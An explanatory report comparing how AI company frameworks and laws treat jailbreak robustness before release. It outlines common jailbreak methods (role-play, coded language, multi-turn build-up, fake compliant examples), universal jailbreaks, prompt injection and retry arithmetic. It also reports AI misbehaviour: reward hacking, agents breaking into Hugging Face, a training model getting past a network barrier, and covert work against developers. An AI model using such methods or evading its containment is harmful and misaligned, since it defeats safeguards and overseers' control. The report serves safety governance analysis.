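# How government and industry frameworks for testing AI models before release treat jailbreak robustness

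## What is a pre-deployment framework, and where do jailbreaks come into it?

A pre-deployment framework is a set of rules, written by a company, legislature or government agency, for deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. The rules specify which dangerous abilities testers should look for, what the developer must do if they find them, and when the developer should hold the model back. Most frameworks cover a short list of severe harms from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on advanced cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously.

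Developers train their models to refuse help with such weapons and attacks, and they add further protections around the models. These measures do little good if a determined person can get past them in an afternoon, usually with a jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misalignment

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the term similarly and adds that jailbreaks vary in severity, with some unlocking only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 article for the Business Standard, describes the common types. An attacker may present the request as role-play, disguise it with coded language or translation, build up to it over several exchanges, or fill the conversation with made-up examples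 of a compliant assistant. These methods work because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and training cannot cover every way of phrasing a request. Chance also matters, since a prompt that fails once may succeed when the attacker repeats or alters it.

A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Each tester sets its own cut-off for "most". The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), set it at more than three quarters. Universal jailbreaks matter because causing serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone who needs a new jailbreak for every question has much more work to do than someone with one that works on nearly all of them.

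In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user or operator. This differs from a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user, who wants a forbidden answer. Gray Swan (2026), a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, has a separate benchmark for prompt injection.

A model can also misbehave without an attacker. Researchers call this misalignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. One example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored to get credit without doing the task. Some frameworks also cover misalignment, and some of the same monitoring tools can detect it. But testing whether strangers can talk a model into helping with a weapon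 reveals little about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to mislead it.

### The layers of safeguards in a released model

A safeguard is any technical measure that stops misuse of a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) catalogues these measures. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four layers of safeguards provide most of the protection against jailbreaks.

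Refusal training acts on the model itself. After training a model on a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of requests to decline, and they reward the answers that human raters prefer, or that another AI system prefers when applying written principles. As the Forum concedes, current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability in place, so a request that the model refuses when asked bluntly may get an answer once the asker rephrases it or splits it into steps. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what the model learns. But much of the same biology is used in vaccine research, and a model may piece together from harmless sources what the filter removed.

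Classifiers are separate AI systems that read prompts or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to act as one, train a model for the job, or fit a small detector called a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity. Some classifiers can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it. Simpler classifiers, at least, can miss a harmful project when the attacker splits it into innocent-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts.

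Developers also monitor for that kind of pattern. They keep logs, search them later, pass suspicious cases to human reviewers and close accounts. This catches misuse that no single message reveals, though often after the model has answered. Finally, access limits determine who can use which version of a model. A developer may check identities, release a model to a small group before the public, or give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely.

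Anthropic lists the same four layers for its model Claude Fable 5. Stacking layers so that if one fails, another may hold is called defence-in-depth. In a hypothetical case, if refusal training stops nine in ten attacks and a classifier stops nine in ten of the rest, one attack in a hundred gets through. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not, since a disguise that fools the model may fool the classifier too.

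Stronger safeguards also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some benign requests as a "safety margin". Any measure of jailbreak resistance therefore needs a measure of over-refusal alongside it, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. For this reason, Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than a thousand adversarial prompts, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart.

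### The reasoning that most frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found safeguards on deployment in all twelve and capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Individual policies differ a good deal, but most follow roughly this order:

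1. Test capability. Testers measure the most that the model can do in a dangerous field, generally before the safeguards go on, and they help it along with extra training, tools and careful prompting.
2. Compare the result with a threshold. In biology the line often falls where a model could significantly help someone with only basic technical training to make a weapon.
3. Add safeguards if the model has crossed the threshold. Several developers did so in 2025 on weaker grounds: they could not rule out that their models had crossed it.
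4. Judge whether the safeguards suffice. Testers attack the protected model, and the developer estimates how much risk remains.
5. Release the model, release it to fewer people, or hold it back and return to the third step.

Jailbreak robustness becomes relevant at step four. A developer that has found a dangerous capability and still wants to release the model has to argue that the public cannot access that capability. Some developers present this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence comes largely from red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers.

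The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes the capability evaluations at step one from the safeguard evaluations at step four. In the demanding form the Forum describes, a capability evaluation tests for the upper limit of what a model can do before safeguards are added, which shows how bad things could get if they all failed. A safeguard evaluation tests how hard the safeguards are to defeat once they are in place, and the Forum advises developers to repeat it whenever they train the model further or give it a new tool. Two models with the same virology score could differ enormously in how easily a user can extract that knowledge, and the capability scores would not show the difference. Scale AI similarly criticizes two existing benchmarks, WMDP and VCT, for testing a model's dual-use knowledge but not the strength of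 its safeguards.

It is just as easy to mistake refusal for lack of knowledge when a model scores badly on dangerous questions with its safeguards on. Microsoft's framework, in the passage METR quotes, does not clearly separate the two. Its lowest risk level for weapons of mass destruction includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about them, and that wording would cover a model trained to refuse as well as one that lacks the knowledge.

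Under this scheme, a model below the threshold faces no special demand for jailbreak robustness, however easily it breaks, because breaking it yields nothing that the framework defines as severe. The scheme therefore depends heavily on step one measuring the capability correctly. For a model above the threshold, one working jailbreak at step four proves that the safeguards can fail, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that they work. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team finds nothing, because the result depends on who the testers were, how many rounds they had and what access they got. Many developers try to compensate by giving testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have.

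### One invented model, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. With its safeguards off, Heron answers questions about laboratory work about as well as a specialist. The company then runs a controlled trial in which beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous protocol, one group with Heron's help and the other with only a search engine. The Heron group gets noticeably further. That difference is Heron's uplift, the extra ability a user gains from the model over the tools already available, and it puts Heron over the company's biology threshold.

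Under its own framework, the company cannot release Heron in its current form. It adds refusal training, a classifier for biology, closer monitoring and a separate version for vetted laboratories, then hires an outside red team to attack the safeguarded model for a month.

Suppose the testers find a handful of jailbreaks, each of which gets an answer to one question and fails on the next. An attacker would need dozens of them, and each attempt would give the monitors another chance to notice the account. The company judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases Heron. Suppose instead that in the third week a tester finds a single wording that gets Heron to answer most of the biology questions. Anyone who has that wording can use Heron almost as if it were the unprotected model that crossed the threshold. The company can fix the classifier and repeat the attack, offer Heron only to the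 vetted laboratories, or wait. Heron's knowledge of biology and its capability results are the same in both cases.

If Heron had not reached the threshold, the same universal jailbreak would have been embarrassing but would not have blocked its release.

### Four kinds of framework

Company policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, are the most detailed, but each applies only to the developer that wrote it. Laws bind every developer within their scope, and those passed so far rely heavily on requiring companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. Government testing programmes let officials and their technical staff examine models, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

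Industry bodies, companies and nonprofits publish standards and benchmarks that others can measure models against. FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a baseline of attacks that a frontier model should withstand, and Gray Swan has published a tracker of 17 benchmarks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scale is open for comment until 21 December and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

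### From Bletchley to the laws of 2026

METR proposed company safety policies in 2023, and a first company tried one that September. Governments took up the idea in November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British hosts had asked companies to publish their policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each, and be ready to pause if those are not in place, a pattern that has lasted. Four large developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but three had not yet given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A month later, at the summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the commitments published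 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised internal and external red-teaming and a published framework with thresholds for severe risk. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks. Nobody could force the companies to keep their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. Legislators were already drawing on these documents, however. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice followed in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with it. California's Senate Bill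 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their capability thresholds. South Korea has passed a law on "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how these laws would affect developers' practices.

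## What do the AI companies' own frameworks require?

The new laws mostly require a company to follow the framework it wrote for itself, so much depends on how that framework is worded. The wording on jailbreaks is usually vague. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised, in different terms, that the safeguards on a dangerous model will withstand misuse, and each leaves the final judgement to its own leadership. Among the large developers, only xAI, which makes the Grok models, has set a numerical standard, which it published in 2025.

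Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued three versions of its policy between February and April 2026, and the clauses that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in 2025 may have changed since then.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest full text. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three fields in which a model might contribute to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

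In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. If a model reaches either threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. High capability in self-improvement requires only tighter security around the model. OpenAI no longer sets a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and tests whether they do, but a jailbreak that got past those refusals would not breach a threshold in the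 framework.

OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools and settings available. This avoids the confusion in Microsoft's lowest risk level, where a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of ability. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since outsiders may later find better ways to draw them out.

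For a model that OpenAI rates High, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Its staff must list the plausible ways a user could cause the harm, match each to a safeguard, and decide how to measure that safeguard and what "efficacy threshold" it must meet. OpenAI should therefore have an internal pass mark for jailbreak resistance whenever it relies on such resistance, but it does not promise to publish it.

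The framework does mention jailbreaks by name. OpenAI describes three claims that it could make about a model to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm with it:

- Robustness. Users cannot obtain the dangerous capability, for instance because the model refuses and is "robust to jailbreaks that would circumvent those refusals".
- Usage monitoring. The model may give some forbidden help, but automated and human monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
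- Trust-based access. The people who can use the model will not use it in the dangerous way.

OpenAI needs only one of these claims for each route to harm, so it could release a model that people can jailbreak if its monitors work fast enough or it gives access only to people it trusts. That is sensible for some threats, such as a long hacking campaign, because the criminal has to keep returning to the model and each visit gives the monitors another chance to detect the misuse. Monitoring is weaker where a few replies would supply most of what an attacker lacks, because closing the account afterwards does not take the information back. OpenAI also limits the exercise to "plausible known" routes to harm, and a new jailbreak is by definition one the company did not know about.

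OpenAI gives examples of evidence that could support each claim. For robustness, it lists red-teaming by experts and automated systems, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, the results of public bounties, and scores on jailbreak benchmarks. For monitoring, it lists detector accuracy and the time the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. The most useful entry is probably the note that red-teamers should record "success per resources". Few safeguards hold forever, so it is more useful for a decision-maker to know what resources it took to break one than to know only that someone broke it. OpenAI warns that these examples are illustrative and not a definitive checklist.

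#### Who tests, and who decides

OpenAI's own staff do most of the testing. The company will bring in outsiders to attack the safeguards if it judges that a release warrants it and good testers are available, and says it may do so "in particular" for models above its High capability threshold. A release can therefore satisfy the framework without any outside red-teaming. OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards from one model to the next, and expects most releases to need little new stress-testing.

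The results go into a Safeguards Report, which sets out the routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the remaining risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The group cannot block a release, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. For a model above High, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards, though it may redact or summarize that information.

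OpenAI's framework is less definite about what happens when a safeguard fails after release. If there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether its safeguards are still sufficient. It does not commit to withdrawing the model or to fixing the problem by a deadline.

Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had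 already released a similar one. Even with these conditions, the jailbreak resistance that OpenAI requires of its own model depends partly on other companies' safeguards.

#### How the standard changed in 2025

Under OpenAI's first framework, staff gave each model one risk score before safeguards and another after them. The company would not release a model that scored above "medium" with its safeguards on. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the AI summit in Paris that it would also stop developing a model that scored above "high" with them on.

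That rule tied release to a grade, which made it look stricter, but OpenAI determined the grade by rerunning its capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. A low score from a model trained to refuse does not show how many hours an attacker would need to get past the refusals. In the second version, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach" and replaces it with separate evidence on each safeguard.

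The new method addresses jailbreaks better, but it is harder for outsiders to enforce. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety work, judged the second version clearly better than the first in its commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it complained that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right, because an outsider could tell if OpenAI released a High model with no safeguards at all, but could hardly prove that the safeguards had failed to minimize the risk "sufficiently".

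### OpenAI's additions in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, counting any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, though OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing before it.

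Under the governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk (the risk left once safeguards are in place) exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". This rule repeats the older standard and does not mention jailbreaks. Usefully, OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that reasoning. A universal jailbreak would be an obvious event to list.

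A model then reached the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, Critical means, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the 2025 text, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

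OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, had put its largest planned training run on hold, and required its strictest security for work on Astra. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it promised to revise. On 1 September, when the revision had not yet been published, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation and set out safeguards for the model, including a section on robustness against cyber abuse. OpenAI therefore specified these safeguards for its first Critical model after it had found signs of the capability, and a standard written at that point is easier to fit to the model than one fixed in advance.

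#### The staged safety reviews of November 2026

Much of what OpenAI added in the autumn concerns models that misbehave without an attacker. In July, its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It is working on a framework to codify the practice.

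OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, with different protections at each:

1. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment.
2. When its own staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely.
3. When outsiders get access, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

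*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article from IT之家, reports that OpenAI's frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. At the second stage, the model can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring to prevent leaks and evasions. The article also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past a network barrier in September. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

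Jailbreaks by outsiders matter mainly at the third stage, because outsiders have no access to the model before then. Safeguards from the first two stages could still help indirectly. For example, a monitor that detects a model attacking a server during training may also detect a customer using the model to attack one. But sandboxing a model during research does not stop outsiders from jailbreaking it after release.

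OpenAI's choice of outside testers shows the same emphasis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI with access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The article also mentions the long-term effectiveness of guardrails, but it doesn't list trying to jailbreak a model before release as a specific task for any of the four.

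### Anthropic's test of persistent misuse

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 had the most detailed standard for protecting a released model against attacks. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Most models at the time needed ASL-2. A model that could significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed ASL-3, which had one standard for releasing the model and another for protecting it from theft.

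If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. It would then apply ASL-3 and test further to confirm that the model did not need the next level up. To release the model, Anthropic had to evaluate whether its protections were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability.

The word "persistent" makes this more demanding than a test of ordinary refusals, because the protections have to hold on the fiftieth attempt as well as the first. Anthropic noted in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards that the policy broke the standard down into seven criteria. In paraphrase, they were:

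1. Threat modelling. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways in which an attacker could misuse the system catastrophically.
2. Defence-in-depth. It had to build several layers of protection.
3. Red-teaming. It had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm.
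4. Rapid remediation. It had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they did not meaningfully help an attacker.
5. Monitoring. It had to decide beforehand what evidence would show that the system was still operating within the accepted level of risk, and review that evidence regularly.
6. Trusted users. It had to set rules for giving vetted people a version with weaker safeguards, backed by other controls.
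7. Third-party environments. It had to explain how the model would meet the same criteria when another company hosted it.

The red-teaming criterion is the real test, and it depends largely on the word "consistently". In the invented case of Heron, the handful of narrow jailbreaks would not necessarily breach the standard. The universal jailbreak probably would, if people with ordinary resources could find it and it gave them information of real use for a weapon.

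The criteria still leave much to judgement. Anthropic set no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of hours for red-teaming, and it did not define "highly unlikely". But an outside reader could see from the seven headings what evidence to look for, and Anthropic arranged its ASL-3 report to supply it. The report covers large-scale human red-teaming, automated tests, a bug bounty, how quickly the company responds to jailbreaks, and early results from a trial that measured uplift with a recently discovered jailbreak. OpenAI's framework lists similar kinds of evidence, but as options.

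Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the protections were sufficient. If they were not, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do so, it had to restrict or withdraw the model.

#### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, saying that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The policy remains a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a brief news item, the policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Capability thresholds had also turned out "far more ambiguous" in practice than the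 company expected.

The separation matters because it means Anthropic commits to less when its safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development in that situation and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead. The argument against it is that this kind of commitment is meant to hold under competitive pressure, and a company in a close race can nearly always say that its lead is too small. OpenAI's clause on competitors has the same weakness, though OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

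Anthropic replaced the pledge with more public reporting. It publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and grades the company's own progress toward them. By April, Anthropic had met one goal directly related to jailbreaks by completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Retention matters because monitors cannot trace an attack spread over several weeks if the company has already deleted the logs. Version 3.2, dated 29 April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of the company's management. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings.

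These are gains in oversight, and OpenAI's framework gives no outside body a comparable right to call for a review. But a reviewer can only report that a safeguard is weak. The earlier policy required Anthropic to fix, restrict or withdraw a model if its safeguard failed the test, which does more to prevent the release of a poorly protected model than published criticism does. In practice, Anthropic has kept the technical protections. Claude Fable 5, released under version 3, has all four of the layers described earlier.

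### xAI's limit of one in twenty

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, set an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" as its criterion for deploying a model. Restricted queries are requests that the company wants its models to refuse, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. To meet the limit, xAI relied mainly on refusal training, instructions built into the system, and filters on inputs and outputs.

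A numerical threshold can be checked in a way that a standard like "sufficiently minimize" can't. If testers put 1,000 restricted queries to a model, it passes if it answers 49 of them and fails if it answers 50. Anyone with the same queries and grading method could repeat the test and find out whether xAI had met its commitment.

The criterion as worded does not specify an attack, so how much protection a rate below 5 per cent indicates depends on how testers ask the questions. If they ask each one once, without a jailbreak, the rate shows only that the model usually refuses undisguised requests for dangerous help. A model that refuses every such request could still answer nearly all of them once somebody adds a universal jailbreak. A rate below 5 per cent is much harder to achieve if testers use the strongest jailbreaks they can find.

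Retries weaken the limit further. If a model answers a given forbidden question 5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is just over half after 14 attempts and about 90 per cent after 45. Real attempts are not independent, since the model will refuse some questions however often the attacker asks and answer others every time. This variation creates another problem, because the limit is an average and doesn't show which questions the model answers. The 49 answers in the example could be scattered among trivial questions, or they could all concern the hardest step in making one pathogen.

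xAI's figure is easier to check than anything in the OpenAI or Anthropic texts, but it measures something less relevant. A better rule would state a limit, as xAI did, and describe the attacker it applies to, as Anthropic's old criteria did. Neither included both. The description would cover how skilled the attacker is, how many hours or attempts the testers get, and which questions count most. OpenAI's "success per resources" is the right kind of measure for such a rule, but OpenAI sets no value for it. The industry is only beginning to agree on common units. The Frontier Model Forum has a draft severity scale, which according to Kumari deals with cybersecurity safeguards, but it does not specify how much a company should tolerate.

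### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a severe risk without mitigation. The company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. The misuse levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and, since the third version, harmful manipulation.

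When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and a safety case, tests the safeguards by red-teaming and other means, and revises both. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. If it does not, the developers hold the model back and improve the safeguards. The 2024 version described a tier of protection at which developers would set a "robustness target" and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met it. That came close to a standard for jailbreaks, though developers would set the target case by case. The 2025 version relies on the safety case instead and gives no general figure for how often or how long an attack must fail.

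In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and assesses how much a model would help someone cause one. If the model would give significant uplift, its risk is "high", and Meta keeps it inside the company until mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate". If the model would uniquely enable the outcome, its risk is "critical", and Meta stops development while it looks for a remedy. Senior leaders make these decisions. The standard is again the risk that remains after mitigation, with no separate measure of jailbreak resistance. This suited Meta, which was then publishing the parameters of its main models, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and no longer needs a jailbreak.

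Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft rates models from low to critical on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and requires safeguards and a further review for those rated high or critical. Executive officers or their delegates decide on release. Amazon sets critical capability thresholds. It says it will evaluate a model again after adding safeguards and will not deploy it until they adequately reduce the risk. Microsoft's safeguards include training a model to refuse, and Amazon's include filters on harmful content, but neither company sets a rate of successful jailbreaks that would block a release.

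### A framework from Shanghai

The best-known Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, is written for AI developers in general. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, published it in July 2025. It uses two kinds of threshold. "Red lines" mark outcomes that developers must not allow, and "yellow lines" are early signs that a model is approaching them. The tests then place a model in one of three zones. Developers may release a green-zone model with routine precautions. They should release a yellow-zone model only under stronger controls, and they should suspend deployment or development of a red-zone model until they have reduced the risk.

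The framework from the laboratory and Concordia resembles the Western ones, but it asks developers to consider a model's capability together with where it will operate and who might misuse it. Jailbreak resistance fits into that assessment because a weakly protected model exposes the same capability to more people. But experts judge which zone a model belongs in, as at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no fixed attack success rate moves it from one zone to another. The framework binds only developers that choose to adopt it.

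### The frameworks compared

Except where the table gives a later date, the entries follow the 2025 texts.

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | Words on robustness or jailbreaks | Who tests and who decides | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity; at Critical, safeguards also during development | "robust to jailbreaks", as one of three possible claims; risk "sufficiently" minimized | Own staff, with outsiders at OpenAI's discretion; chief executive or delegate decides, board can reverse | More safeguards or a narrower release; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
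| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Failure to show that a model is sufficiently below a threshold | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse", with seven criteria | Own staff and bounty hunters; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Since April 2026 a trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Interim measures, restriction or withdrawal. Since February 2026, no pledge to pause without a significant lead |
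| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A critical capability level | Adequate safety case; no numerical limit | Red-teaming and other tests; internal governance body decides | No general release until the safety case is adequate |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Restricted queries, such as those about biological or chemical weapons | "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries"; no attack specified | Company tests; named risk owners have responsibility | Model fails the criterion for deployment |
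| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Significant uplift towards a defined catastrophe | No separate jailbreak standard; remaining risk must be moderate | Company and outside experts; senior leaders decide | No release at high risk; development stops at critical |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | High or critical rating | No numerical limit | Company tests; executive officers or delegates decide | Further mitigation and review before release |
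| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | A critical capability threshold | Safeguards must adequately reduce the risk; no numerical limit | Company tests, with some outside experts; senior leaders decide | No deployment until safeguards are adequate |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Yellow or red zone | No fixed attack success rate | Left to the developer that adopts it | Tighter controls in yellow; suspension in red |

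## What do laws require developers to test?

Laws are harder to change than the frameworks companies write for themselves, but the main ones require quite different things. The European Union requires adversarial testing, and a voluntary code accompanying its law calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking. California mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. China's standard sets minimum numbers of test questions and fixed pass rates, but it doesn't require any of the questions to be jailbreaks.

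### The testing duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Roughly, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on those models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

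Article 55 obliges a provider to run adversarial tests and act on what it finds, but it does not set a score the model must reach or specify what the testers should attack. One team might try to get an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, while another might try to break through the classifiers around the finished product. Both could call their work adversarial testing, but only the second would measure jailbreak resistance.

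The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the frontier, and urged the European Commission to update it.

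### How the Code of Practice deals with jailbreaks

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a provider can meet its duties under Article 55. A company that signs the chapter commits to a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model.

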